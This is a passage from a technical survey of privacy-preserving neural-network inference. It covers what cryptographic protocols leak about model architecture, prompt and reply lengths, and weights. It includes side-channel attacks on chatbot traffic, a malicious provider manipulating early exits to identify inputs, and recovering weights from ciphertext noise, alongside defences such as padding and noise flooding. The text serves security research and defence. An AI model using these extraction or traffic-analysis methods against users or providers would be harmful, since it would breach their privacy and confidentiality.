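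HE-MAN's other version uses Concrete, a library for a scheme that bootstraps frequently. This version uses the same parameters for all networks at a given security level, so they don't reveal a network's depth. It is more accurate than the CKKS version but slower, taking 112 seconds instead of 8 for the smaller network and 1,672 instead of 236 for LeNet-5. Nocker and colleagues first state that the parameters leak nothing sensitive, but later mention that they include the expected range of the inputs, measured on sample data. The samples may come from the training set, in which case the range leaks a little about the training data.

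The client can also learn about the architecture from the preparation it has to do. It makes a separate key for each distance by which the server rotates packed numbers, so a server that requests only the keys it needs reveals something about how it arranges its matrices. TenSEAL, the library behind HE-MAN's CKKS version, normally requires the client to encrypt its input in a special way if the first layer is a convolution, so the client can identify that layer. Nocker and colleagues avoid this leak by using a general matrix multiplication, which is slower.

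*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the server has the client evaluate certain non-linear functions, as in Orlandi and colleagues' older design, and return fresh ciphertexts. The parameters allow a depth of 13, but this limits only the longest stretch between two calls to the client, so it reveals little about the depth of the whole network. The client can learn more about that depth by counting the calls, which does no harm here because the model's weights are public.

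### Skipped zeros

Developers often prune a network by setting unimportant weights to zero. In Choi and colleagues' Impala, each zero in a filter lets the server skip a rotation, a multiplication and an addition. In ordinary matrix layers, the server multiplies a ciphertext of packed numbers by many weights at once, so it can skip the step only if all those weights are zero.

If the server saves time by skipping zero weights, its response time can reveal how many there are. Suppose the hospital knows that a layer has 10,000 filter weights and that each non-zero weight takes the server a millisecond. If the layer takes two seconds instead of ten, about 8,000 of its weights are zero, though the hospital doesn't learn which ones. In an interactive protocol, the hospital can time each layer separately. If the server evaluates the whole network before responding, the hospital learns only the total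 time.

*Faster CryptoNets* (Chou, Beal et al., 2018) also rounds the remaining weights to powers of two, so that the encrypted multiplications require less computation. A client that knows this has a short list of possible values for each weight and can use it to correct errors in an extracted copy.

Pruning can leak information about a model even to an attacker who measures no timings. *TeleSparse* (2025) gives zero-knowledge proofs that a pruned model produced an answer. Anyone can read the proportion of zero weights from the key used to check the proofs, so the simulator in the security proof must receive this number too. The paper calls this "a form of leakage".

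In *Comet* (2025), several servers run a language model on shares and skip the zeros among its intermediate values. The servers learn how many values are zero but not where they are. The paper defends this leak by arguing that the number depends mainly on the model's size, which major providers publish, and varies little between inputs. Because the number still varies with the input, the leak concerns the client's prompt as well as the model.

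### Whether the architecture is worth hiding

The architecture is often already public, because the provider uses a published one such as that of Llama 3 8B. In Wei and colleagues' Gecko, the private part may be a single linear layer, which leaves little architecture to hide. Hiding the architecture also gives limited protection against extraction, since one of the 2026 attacks on convolutional networks recovers it along with the weights. It does withhold information that simpler attacks assume the attacker has.

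Some owners want to hide their model's architecture. Irregular, a security company that worked on the white paper with Anthropic, says the model owner wants to keep both architecture and weights confidential. 0DIN's *Layers Disclosure*, a page that defines one kind of leak for a bug-bounty programme, calls layer configurations valuable trade secrets and warns that attackers could use them to replicate a model or tailor attacks to it.

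The most practical risk may be that a client can identify the base model from its dimensions. For example, a transformer with 32 blocks, hidden states of 4,096 numbers, inner layers of 14,336 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens matches Llama 3 8B. Mistral 7B has the same first three dimensions but a vocabulary of 32,000. The client can download Llama and compare its answers with the service's. If they are similar, the client has a near copy of the model, and only the fine-tuning is still secret.

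### Padding the network

Reagen and colleagues mention two ways to disguise the model's shape, padding the layers and adding null layers, but leave both to future work. To widen a layer, the laboratory adds neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. To add a layer, it inserts one that multiplies by 1 and then applies ReLU, which changes nothing because the previous ReLU has already set the negative numbers to zero. The hospital sees only masked values, so it can't tell the dummy neurons from the real ones.

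(A dummy layer doesn't work with the squaring function of CryptoNets, because it would square the values again.)

For example, a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, and 10 outputs needs 784·100 + 100·50 + 50·10 = 83,900 multiplications. The table shows the overhead of disguising its architecture.

| Layer widths the client sees | Multiplications | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
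| 784, 100, 50, 10 (no padding) | 83,900 | 150 |
| 784, 128, 128, 10 | 118,016 | 256 |
| 784, 128, 128, 128, 10 | 134,400 | 384 |
| 784, 512, 512, 512, 10 | 930,816 | 1,536 |

In the last row, the provider runs every model as the largest network it permits, so the client learns only the maximum size. This takes about 11 times as many multiplications and 10 times as many ReLUs. The ReLUs matter more in an interactive protocol, where they take up to 93% of the time, according to Diaa and colleagues. Padding therefore adds little overhead when a provider's models are all about the same size, but a lot when some are much smaller than others.

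A server that pads its network with dummy neurons to hide its layer sizes must compute them in full, because skipping the zeros would change the response time and reveal the padding. A malicious client can also find the dummies by adding 1 to its share of a neuron's output and checking whether the score changes, unless the protocol uses authentication tags to detect altered shares.

### Universal circuits

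Cryptographers have a more general solution, private function evaluation, in which the function is one party's secret input. The usual method is a universal circuit, which can simulate any circuit up to a certain size. *Improving the Efficiency of Private Function Evaluation via Optimized Universal Circuits* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the parties run an ordinary garbled-circuit protocol on the universal circuit, which takes a description of the private function as an input. The client therefore sees the same circuit whatever the function is.

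In *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) reduced the size of a universal circuit for n gates from 4.5n log₂ n to about 3n log₂ n. They also proved that their approach can't go below 2.95n log₂ n, so it can't shrink the circuit much further.

Suppose each multiplication in the digit classifier, together with the addition that follows, takes 400 gates. The network then has about 34 million (2²⁵) gates, and the universal circuit is 3·25 = 75 times as large, with 2.5 billion AND gates. A standard garbling method uses 32 bytes per AND gate, so classifying one digit would need about 80 GB of communication. Padding to the largest permitted network takes far less communication, but it hides only which network of that general form the laboratory runs.

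An alternative by Mohassel and Sadeghian separately hides a circuit's wiring and the type of each gate. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) lists what their scheme still reveals: the numbers of inputs, outputs and gates. The number of gates roughly indicates the network's size unless the laboratory adds dummy gates.

The parties could also garble a complete processor and make the program a secret input. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RV2GC* that an existing garbled processor took 13 to 4,043 times as long as their own system, which garbles only the instructions it needs. Their system requires a public program, so it can't hide the architecture. The existing processor also used public information to skip gates, so it could skip fewer if the program were secret.

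### Recent systems that hide the architecture

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a fundamental tension between efficiency and stronger model privacy, because hiding the architecture rules out optimizations designed for it. For zero-knowledge proofs of inference, the slowdown now looks modest. In *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) have the provider commit to the architecture as well as the weights and prove that the committed architecture is valid. Earlier proofs for convolutional networks revealed the number and order of layers, the filter sizes, the strides and the connections that skip layers. The new scheme hides all of these, and for VGG16, an image classifier, proving in batches of 64 was only 30% slower than with the best earlier scheme. But the input is public in this setting, so the hospital couldn't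 use the system for a patient's file.

*GuardianMPC* (Hashemi, Forte and Ganji, 2025) uses garbled circuits to provide private function evaluation for neural networks, and protects against malicious parties who might plant a backdoor in the weights or architecture. Its experiments cover simple and convolutional networks. The party that evaluates a garbled circuit can still see its size, so without padding that party can distinguish small models from large ones.

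A provider can also hide which of several models answered. Help Net Security's *Researchers build an encrypted routing layer for private AI inference* describes SecureRouter, which chooses a model for each query without exposing the choice in plaintext. SecureRouter cut average inference time by a factor of 1.95 compared with always using one large model. If the speedup comes from sending easier queries to smaller models, the response time is evidence of which model ran. Delaying every answer to match the slowest would hide the choice but eliminate the speedup for the client.

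## What the protocol reveals about prompt and response length

The hospital's patient file always contains two numbers, so its size reveals nothing about the patient. But language model prompts and replies vary in length. Encryption hides the tokens but not how many there are, because each extra token adds data to send and computation to run.

The model in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* processes encrypted DNA sequences in groups of eight tokens. Its main task uses 103 tokens, or 13 groups. Three other tasks use 13, 51 and 68 tokens, which would fill two, seven and nine groups, so the number of groups identifies the task. If the server loads a separate classifier for each task, it already has this information, but an eavesdropper could infer the task from the upload size.

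Interactive protocols make the length just as visible. *CipherPrune* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that BOLT, an earlier two-party protocol, takes about ten minutes and 60 GB of traffic to run GPT-2 on 128 tokens, and about an hour and 200 GB on 512 tokens.

Replies leak their length because the model generates them one token at a time. Kanpak and Unat (2026) report in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* that earlier systems need a round trip to the client for every generated token. Their system, AR-HE, selects each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model, so the client can send its prompt and go offline until the reply is ready. AR-HE takes 544 seconds to generate one token with GPT-2 small on an H100. The server can still count the steps it runs, and an observer can estimate that number from how long the client waits.

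### Who can see the lengths

The server needs the number of tokens, at least to the nearest ciphertext, to select the computation to run. If several servers compute on shares, each of them sees this number. A network observer, such as an internet provider, sees only the size and timing of messages and has to infer the number of tokens from them.

Fan and colleagues let the server learn the sequence length and the running time. If a protocol sends one message per token, its security definition must also list the reply's length as leakage, because the simulator needs that length to produce the right number of messages.

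If the schedule is determined by the public lengths, timing reveals nothing beyond those lengths. Kanpak and Unat's bootstrapping schedule has this property because their formula calculates the amount of bootstrapping for each token before the run starts, using only the context length.

### What attackers have learned from lengths

The evidence that lengths are sensitive comes from attacks on ordinary services. In these services, the provider reads every prompt, and TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects only the connection. TLS adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message, so an observer can still tell how long the text is.

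Many chatbots send each token as soon as they generate it. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used the packet sizes to find the number of characters in each token, then had a language model guess the words. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, in traffic from 28 commercial models. They sent 100 versions of a question on this topic 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on packet sizes and arrival times. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

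McDonald and Bar Or also project that, if one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an attacker could find 5% to 20% of those conversations on the same 17 models without any false alarms. This projection is less certain because the 11,716 background questions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, and at that rate most alarms would be false. They recommend interpreting the projection conservatively.

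An attacker can also infer the number of tokens without seeing individual packets. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) attacked services that may send the whole reply at once. Their attacker knows the task and sees the sizes of the encrypted request and response and the time between them. Since a model takes roughly the same time for each token, the response time reveals the number of tokens.

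In the first experiment, the attacker tried to identify the language a user was translating into. The same sentence has a different length in each language, and the number of bytes per token also differs by language. The attacker measured both effects on 1,000 sentences per language, then matched a user's requests against these profiles. With timing measured between servers in Ohio and Oregon, average precision on three translation models was 76% to 83% after 50 requests by the same user. In tests with exact token counts on one of the models, precision was 48% after one request and 66% after ten.

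The second experiment covered models that put a text into one of two classes and then explain their choice. A model often writes longer explanations for one class than for the other. With Gemma2-9B, the attacker identified the class 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's headline figures, above 70%, come from prompts whose examples also had longer explanations for the class that the model already tended to explain at greater length. With such prompts, the attacker was right 74.7% of the time against GPT-4o over the internet.

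### Which attacks carry over to encrypted inference

None of these experiments attacked a cryptographic protocol. The keylogging attack by Weiss and colleagues should fail against such a protocol, because a ciphertext normally has the same size regardless of which token it encrypts.

*Whisper Leak* would lose most of its signal for the same reason. For one Mistral model, McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers scored 100% using packet sizes but at most 64% using only timing. No timing-only classifier scored above 86% for any model. Some of this signal might survive encryption, since the packet sequence also shows roughly how many tokens the reply has.

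The attack on classification applies to private inference almost unchanged. It needs the token counts of the input and the reply, and a server running private inference normally knows both exactly. If the hospital asked for a diagnosis with an explanation, the length of the explanation could give the server a hint about the diagnosis.

The translation attack relies on the number of bytes in the text, which ciphertexts hide. The server could instead compare the token counts of the prompt and the reply. This might reveal some languages, since Korean takes about twice as many tokens as the others in one of the three models. But Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie did not test token counts alone.

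McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which Carlini and Nasr found that services using draft tokens respond faster when the text is easy to predict. The private draft-checking protocol by Li and colleagues is also faster on predictable text, because it needs fewer secure steps when the private model accepts more of the drafts.

Cryptography may even make timing attacks easier, because when a protocol takes minutes to generate a single token, ordinary network delays hardly matter. GPT-4o's response times, by contrast, correlated only weakly with its token counts, probably because of server load and optimisations, so the attackers had to send their own requests to calibrate.

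### Shortcuts that depend on the input

Private inference is slow, so designers look for work to skip. If the amount of work a protocol skips depends on the prompt's content, the protocol reveals more than the prompt's length.

CipherPrune removes unimportant tokens at every layer. Working on secret shares, the client and server compute each token's importance, measured as the average attention it receives, and compare it with a threshold. They then reveal how many tokens passed, use secret swaps to move the others to the end of the list, and cut them off. Both parties learn how many tokens remain at each layer, but not which ones. Zhang, Xue and colleagues argue that revealing these counts doesn't compromise the client's data.

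That argument is doubtful. In the experiments, the system pads every input to 128 tokens, although inputs in one dataset averaged 48.5. The first layer then removes most of the padding, so the number of remaining tokens roughly reveals the length that the padding would have hidden.

The token counts at later layers reveal more than the prompt length alone. A length of up to 128 tokens carries at most seven bits of information. Twelve successive counts, one for each layer of BERT-Base, could in principle carry about 56 bits, though the counts are related and real prompts would reveal far less. The server owns the model, so it can run guessed prompts through it and check which produce the same counts.

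CipherPrune also uses polynomials that take less computation for the less important of the remaining tokens. To do this, it shows both parties a list that marks each important token with a 1 and the rest with a 0. Zhang, Xue and colleagues consider the list safe because the pruning has hidden the tokens' original positions. But the swaps keep the remaining tokens in order. Suppose a layer removes one token out of six and the list for the other five is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The first important token was originally first or second, and the other was fourth or fifth. The server therefore learns roughly where the important tokens are, which goes beyond the token counts that the threat model mentions.

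BOLT avoids this leak by removing half of the tokens whatever the prompt contains. This fixed rule makes inference slower. BOLT takes 245 seconds on BERT-Base, while CipherPrune takes 115 seconds without the faster polynomials and 79 with them.

A fixed rule can still save a lot of work. In *MPCACHE*, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that discards unimportant entries from the KV cache after reading the prompt, then selects a small part of the remainder for each new token. All parties know how many entries it discards, but a preset ratio determines this number. The positions of the selected entries stay in shares. Fetching entries from secret positions is slow, so MPCache selects whole clusters of neighbouring tokens, which in one example cut the time for this step from 4.8 seconds to 0.07. Overall, generation becomes up to twice as fast. However, the ratio has to suit the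 task. On a question-answering test, discarding 70% of the entries lowered the score from 31.2 to 30.5, and discarding 75% lowered it to 28.9.

To skip neurons whose output is zero, Comet's servers shuffle the list of zeros and non-zeros under a secret permutation and then reveal the shuffled list, so they learn the number of zeros. *Comet* explains that the shuffle is necessary because an attacker could otherwise submit known inputs and compare the resulting patterns of zeros with a user's.

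The shuffle may not prevent this. To save time, the protocol shuffles the model's weights only once, in advance, which implies that every query uses the same permutation. If one prompt produces the pattern 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and another produces 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the servers can detect that the two prompts activate almost the same neurons, even without knowing which ones. A server that also submits prompts as an ordinary user could then run the comparison that the shuffle was meant to stop.

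The paper considers what an attacker could learn from the number of zeros over repeated queries, and proposes adding noise that marks some zeros as non-zero. The noise doesn't affect accuracy because it only makes the servers do some unnecessary work. The strongest noise tested reduced Comet's speedup on Llama2-7B from 2.69 to 2.01 times. The noise hides the exact number of zeros, but the servers could still compare patterns if the permutation is fixed.

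Some networks save time by stopping at an early layer, called an exit, when the confidence score there is high enough. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes a malicious cloud provider that supplies a model manipulated to make inputs of a chosen kind stop at a particular exit. The provider then recognises these inputs from the response time, without access to the input, the output or any internal state. A server that runs encrypted inference has no access to those either, but the protocol must reveal to it when to stop, so the same attack would apparently work. Malicious security alone wouldn't prevent it, since the trusted party in the security definition accepts any weights the server supplies.

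### Padding the prompt

The client can hide its prompt's length from the server by adding dummy tokens before encrypting. It also has to send an encrypted mask that makes the attention step ignore them, because a public mask would reveal the length.

Padding a 300-token prompt to 512 tokens increases the work in the linear layers by a factor of 1.7. Attention compares every token with every other, so its work grows by a factor of (512/300)², or about 2.9.

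The client can save some of this work by padding the prompt only to the next of a few permitted lengths, called buckets. With k buckets, the server learns at most log₂ k bits about the prompt's length on average. The table shows the options for a 300-token prompt when the maximum is 512.

| Permitted lengths | Most bits revealed on average | Padded length | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any length from 1 to 512 | 9 | 300 | 1.0 |
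| Multiples of 64 | 3 | 320 | 1.1 |
| Multiples of 128 | 2 | 384 | 1.6 |
| 256 or 512 | 1 | 512 | 2.9 |
| 512 only | 0 | 512 | 2.9 |

A rare bucket reveals more than the average. If only 1% of prompts need the longest bucket, a client that uses it narrows the possibilities by a factor of 100, which reveals about 6.6 bits. The bits add up over a conversation, so ten prompts with four buckets could reveal up to 20 bits on average.

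Padding adds a lot of overhead when the natural lengths are far apart. To make the genomic model's 13-token task look like its 103-token task, the client would have to send about eight times as many tokens, and attention would take about 63 times as much computation.

Ordinary chatbot providers have chosen a defence against network observers that adds less overhead. Paganini reports in *AI chat privacy at risk* that OpenAI and Microsoft Azure now add random text to streamed responses, and that Mistral has introduced something similar. McDonald and Bar Or found that this lowered their attack's score on one Azure model from 97.5% to 92.9%. They think the remaining risk is probably impractical to exploit with current attacks. Sending five tokens at a time or adding decoy packets had similar effects on another model. None of these measures hides anything from the server. Random padding is also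 weaker than buckets against repeated queries, because an attacker can average out the randomness.

### Hiding the end of the reply

A language model ends its reply by generating an end-of-sequence token. If the client receives each token, it can stop at that one, but the server then learns the reply's length. To hide the length, the client has to continue with dummy tokens. In a system that keeps the tokens encrypted on the server, the server can't recognise the end, so it has to run for a fixed number of steps. The client discards whatever comes after the end-of-sequence token.

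If replies average 120 tokens and every run takes 512 steps, the server runs about 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. At 544 seconds per step, a 120-token reply would take 18 hours without padding and more than three days with it. The attention work grows even faster, because each new token attends to a longer cache. If the prompt is also padded from 300 to 512 tokens, attention during generation takes about nine times as much computation as it would without padding.

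Buckets also reduce this overhead. The server could compute an encrypted flag that shows whether the reply has ended, and have the client decrypt it every 64 steps and answer "continue" or "stop". A 120-token reply would then take 128 steps instead of 512, and the server would learn which of eight buckets the length falls into, which reveals at most three bits on average. The client would have to be online for each check.

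Full padding can add little delay when a task's outputs have similar lengths. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimate that padding every translation to the token count of the longest language would increase response time by 93% on one model but only about 13% on the other two, whose token counts vary less between languages. They also found that asking for a "60-word explanation" in the classification task reduced the attacker's success against GPT-4o from 88% to 62%, but success against Gemma2-9B rose from 79% to 80%.

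## Weight leakage through homomorphic ciphertexts

Prompt lengths and response times can give the server information about the client. Homomorphic ciphertexts can also leak information about the model's weights to the client, who holds the decryption key. If a hospital sends encrypted data to a laboratory's model, the hospital can decrypt the score it gets back and examine every number in the reply, including the noise. IND-CPA, the standard security requirement, doesn't protect the laboratory from this because it limits only what people without the key can learn.

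### Reading weights from the noise

In the one-layer protocol, the hospital could read the weights (2, 1) from the first entry of the reply, because it had chosen the random numbers 412 and 158 that the laboratory multiplied. *More Efficient Lattice-based OLE from Circuit-private Linear HE with Polynomial Overhead* (de Castro, Kim and colleagues) describes the same leak in BFV, the homomorphic scheme that Gazelle uses. When a server multiplies a BFV ciphertext by a number and adds a mask in the ordinary way, the client can recover both the number and the mask.

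Even if the laboratory disguises the first entry, the noise can reveal the weights. Real ciphertexts have thousands of positions, each with its own error, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the weights are 3 and −2. The hospital encrypts its first input with errors 5 and 2 in the two positions, and its second input with errors 7 and 1. The laboratory multiplies the first ciphertext by 3 and the second by −2 and adds them, which combines the errors in the same way:

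- first position: 3·5 − 2·7 = 1
- second position: 3·2 − 2·1 = 4

The hospital knows its own errors and finds the noise values 1 and 4 in the reply. It solves 5w₁ + 7w₂ = 1 and 2w₁ + w₂ = 4 to get (w₁, w₂) = (3, −2).

The laboratory's mask doesn't prevent this. In the toy scheme, decryption leaves 100 times the message plus the noise. If the result in the first position is −1 and the mask is 62, the hospital sees 6101. The mask makes the 61 random but doesn't change the noise, so the remainder after dividing by 100 is still 1.

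Rounding and key switching complicate the attack in real schemes. The server often divides every entry of a ciphertext by a constant and rounds the results. Dividing by 10 turns the noise values 1 and 4 into 0.1 and 0.4, which the rounding error can hide. After rotating a ciphertext or multiplying two together, the server must also convert the result back to the hospital's original key, using conversion keys that the hospital supplied. These keys add noise that depends on the digits of the ciphertext. The hospital then no longer has simple linear equations to solve.

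However, these steps usually involve no new randomness. Kluczniak notes in *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice* that the output of ordinary bootstrapping depends entirely on the input ciphertext and the evaluation key. If the hospital suspects that the laboratory uses a particular model, it can run the same software with that model's weights and compare the result with the laboratory's reply number by number. A client with a near copy of the model could use the same method to test guesses about a few changed weights.

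The noise can also reveal how many layers the network has. *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing* (2018) suggests that a client could test for this by choosing how much more noise its ciphertext can absorb and checking whether the result is corrupted. If each layer multiplies the noise by ten and decryption fails at a million, a ciphertext that starts with a noise of 50 decrypts correctly after four layers but not after five.

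### Circuit privacy

The proof for one layer relied on circuit privacy, meaning that the reply reveals only the value it encrypts. The formal definition uses a simulator that gets only the public keys pk and the result. For every permitted function C and all valid encryptions c₁, …, cₖ of m₁, …, mₖ, it requires

Δ((sk, Sim(pk, C(m₁, …, mₖ))), (sk, Eval(pk, C, c₁, …, cₖ))) ≤ μ(λ)

Here Eval is the server's computation, and μ is negligible, as before. The secret key sk appears on both sides because the hospital has it. The statistical distance Δ is half the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the absolute difference between each outcome's probabilities on the two sides. It limits how well anyone can tell the two sides apart, regardless of computing power.

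The laboratory could try to meet this definition by adding a fresh encryption of zero to its reply. This leaves the message unchanged and hides the pattern in the first entry, but it adds only a little noise. If that noise is a random whole number from −3 to 3, the hospital sees a value between −2 and 4 in the first position instead of 1. If it submits the same ciphertexts 10,000 times and averages the values in that position, the result is within a few hundredths of 1.

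### Noise flooding

In noise flooding, the server adds a fresh encryption of zero and then far more noise than the computation could have produced. Suppose the computation's noise is at most B₁, and the server adds a random whole number between −B₂ and B₂. A simulator that doesn't know the weights can add the same kind of random number to a noiseless ciphertext. The statistical distance between the simulator's noise and the server's total noise is at most B₁/B₂.

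For example, with B₂ = 1,000, a noise of 4 shifts the range [−1,000, 1,000] to [−996, 1,004]. Only 4 of the 2,001 equally likely values lie outside the original range, so the best distinguisher has an advantage of about 0.2%.

That is far too much for a cryptographic guarantee. If the computation's noise can reach 2²⁰ and the laboratory wants a distance of 2⁻⁸⁰, it has to add noise of up to 2¹⁰⁰. The distances also add up, so returning a million ciphertexts of 8,192 positions each weakens the bound by a factor of about 2³³, to 2⁻⁴⁷.

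The flooding noise must still be small enough for decryption to round correctly, so the ciphertext modulus has to grow. A larger modulus weakens the encryption unless the polynomials also get longer. TFHE, a scheme with fast bootstrapping, usually has a modulus of 32 to 54 bits, but Kluczniak estimates that flooding requires more than 110 bits.

### Repeated bootstrapping

Ducas and Stehlé (2016), in *Sanitization of FHE ciphertexts*, proposed that the server add a moderate amount of noise, bootstrap the ciphertext to reduce the noise, and repeat both steps several times.

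Suppose one round brings any two ciphertexts of the same message within statistical distance δ. One can then think of the two ciphertexts as becoming identical with probability 1 − δ. Once identical, they stay identical, because later rounds treat them the same way. They remain different after k rounds only if every round fails to make them identical, so the distance is at most δᵏ. With δ = 2⁻¹⁰, eight rounds bring the distance to at most 2⁻⁸⁰.

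Ducas and Stehlé suggested 8 to 16 rounds for FHEW, a predecessor of TFHE, but cautioned that this was a rough estimate. Kluczniak later found that their parameters can't provide circuit privacy, because they leave too little room to add the noise and still decrypt correctly. With polynomials of 1,024 coefficients or fewer, which many fast bootstrapping schemes use, the method can't bring the distance below about 2⁻³⁰.

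### Sanitising a ciphertext in one pass

Kluczniak's own method randomises the bootstrapping itself, so one pass is enough. Bootstrapping repeatedly splits large numbers into small digits and multiplies these by noisy key material. If digits can be negative, there are many ways to split each number. For example, 13 is 8 + 4 + 1 but also 16 − 2 − 1. Choosing a split at random randomises the noise in the result. At the end, the server adds a fresh encryption of zero and a little more noise.

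Sanitising a ciphertext with this method takes 0.9 to 1.3 seconds for a statistical distance of about 2⁻⁸⁰, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 seconds for ordinary bootstrapping. Repeated bootstrapping takes 1.56 to 7.88 times as long as this method, depending on the parameters. The server has to sanitise only the ciphertexts it returns. If it evaluates the whole network itself and returns ten scores, this adds roughly ten seconds without parallel processing. Returning 10,000 intermediate values in separate ciphertexts would add about three hours.

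Bourse and Izabachène (2022), in *Plug-and-play sanitization for TFHE*, report that sanitising adds almost no overhead if the server already has a large supply of suitable random numbers. But Kluczniak calculates that, at the speed Bourse and Izabachène reported, generating fresh random ciphertexts for a single bootstrapping would take 7.6 hours. Their test reused one such ciphertext to keep the computation feasible.

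*Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* (Hwang, 2025) leaves the bootstrapping unchanged and adds one light randomisation step before it and another after it. These steps are the only extra work, so the running time should be close to that of ordinary bootstrapping.

### Randomising the weights instead of the noise

For linear layers, de Castro and colleagues found a way to avoid both flooding and bootstrapping. BFV messages wrap around at a modulus, say 100. Multiplying by a weight of 3 therefore gives the same message as multiplying by 103, 203 or −97, but the four multipliers turn an error of 5 into 15, 515, 1,015 and −485. The server picks one of these multipliers at random and adds a fresh encryption with moderately larger noise. With suitable distributions, the total noise is statistically close to noise that doesn't depend on the weight.

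The ciphertext modulus needs to be only slightly larger than in ordinary BFV. For computing ax + b, where the client supplies x and the server supplies a and b, the method uses half the communication of the best earlier protocol and takes 33% less time on a 100 Mbps connection. The proof covers only functions of this form, so Gazelle's layers, which also rotate packed numbers, would need a further argument.

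*Ciphertext-Simulatable HE from BFV with Randomized Evaluation* (Hwang, Min and Song, 2025) also randomises the evaluation in BFV. For BGV, a closely related scheme, Costache, Nürnberger and Silde (2023) argue that semi-honest circuit privacy is possible without flooding if it only has to hold against efficient attackers. Their argument can't apply to a server that only multiplies a ciphertext by a weight and returns the result, because the client could read the weight from the reply.

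### Why CKKS needs so much noise

CKKS doesn't fit the simulation definition because its results are approximate, while the simulator gets the exact result. Kluczniak and Santato, in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, therefore define circuit privacy as a guessing game. The attacker chooses messages and two functions whose exact results on those messages are equal. It knows the secret key and all the randomness used to encrypt the messages. The server evaluates one of the functions, and the attacker uses the returned ciphertext to guess which one.

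Suppose the attacker encrypts 10 with an error of 1, so the ciphertext contains 11. The functions x² and x² + 10x − 100 both give 100 for an input of 10, but for 11 they give 121 and 131. The attacker can compute both numbers in advance, so it can tell which function the server used unless the server adds noise.

Averaging N replies makes independent noise √N times smaller, so if the noise has standard deviation σ, the attacker needs roughly (σ/10)² replies to tell 121 from 131. The noise must be about 2⁶⁴ times the gap between the two numbers to withstand an attack with 2¹²⁸ replies. Kluczniak and Santato prove more generally that the noise must grow exponentially with the security parameter λ, and that an efficient attack exists if it is significantly smaller.

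The added noise costs the result

λ/2 + 3 + log₂ T + ½ log₂ n

bits of precision, where n is the number of coefficients. T is the largest error that any function in a chosen class can produce. Using the error of the actual function would reveal something about that function. The class itself can still reveal, for example, how many successive multiplications the server may perform.

For 128-bit security, Kluczniak and Santato calculate that the server must add 85.5 bits of noise for a model of depth 1 and width 1, and 127.5 bits for one of depth 3 and width 256. At the common scale of 2⁴⁰, either amount would make the result unusable. To keep 20 correct bits despite 85 bits of noise, the scale would have to be at least 2¹⁰⁵. An 881-bit modulus has room for 22 factors of 40 bits but only eight of 105 bits, so the network could perform far fewer multiplications without bootstrapping.

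A provider that limits queries can use less noise. By the same rough calculation, if it allows a million queries and accepts an attacker's advantage of one in a million, the noise needs to be about 2³⁰ times the gap instead of 2⁶⁴.

Encrypting the weights under a second key, as in the design with a rented cloud, doesn't avoid the problem. Kluczniak and Santato call it a myth that computing on ciphertexts under several keys ensures circuit privacy by itself. The laboratory has to add about the same amount of noise when it partially decrypts the result. (Flooding can also protect the client's key when others see its decryptions.)

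### What implementations leave out

*XONN* points out that Juvekar and colleagues proposed two ways to make Gazelle circuit private but included neither in the implementation they timed. The first is noise flooding. The second, which requires extra communication, decrypts the ciphertext inside a secure two-party computation, where the client inputs its key and the server inputs the ciphertext.

With flooding, Gazelle's ciphertext modulus would have to grow from 60 to 180 bits, and its polynomials from 2,048 to 8,192 coefficients. *XONN* estimates that this would make the homomorphic part 3 to 3.6 times slower. The effect on the total is smaller, because garbled circuits take most of the time:

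| Network | Total time as published | Estimated total time with flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 0.81 s | 1.16–1.27 s |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 12.9 s | 15.48–16.25 s |

*XONN* presents a competing system, so its developers stood to benefit if Gazelle looked slower. But they used the lower estimates in their comparisons, and XONN is faster with or without the correction. On the digit classifier, XONN is 7.7 times faster than the corrected Gazelle and 5.4 times faster than the published one.

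Leaving out circuit privacy matters more than these modest slowdowns suggest. Kluczniak argues that current homomorphic schemes require the client to send keys and ciphertexts ten times larger than a deep neural network. The client could therefore download the model with less traffic, and one of the main reasons not to allow the download is to keep the weights confidential.

The gap persists in newer systems such as the September 2026 one in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, which applies no flooding when the client decrypts and re-encrypts intermediate values. Its developers measured how much room remains for noise but left choosing a secure amount to future work, and they call the model's confidentiality "operational rather than cryptographic". Flooding alone wouldn't make it cryptographic, because the client sees the intermediate values themselves.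 If the weights weren't already public, the client could recover them from those values by ordinary regression.

*General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) claims that a semi-honest client won't learn the model's parameters. To guarantee this, a protocol that returns CKKS ciphertexts must provide circuit privacy for every one of them. FESC also needs circuit privacy when it converts ciphertexts to shares, a step its proof assumes is secure.

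A client can submit the same ciphertext twice and compare the replies. If the first entry is identical both times, the server isn't randomising its ciphertexts. If the first entries differ, the server may still be adding too little noise.

### Malformed keys and ciphertexts

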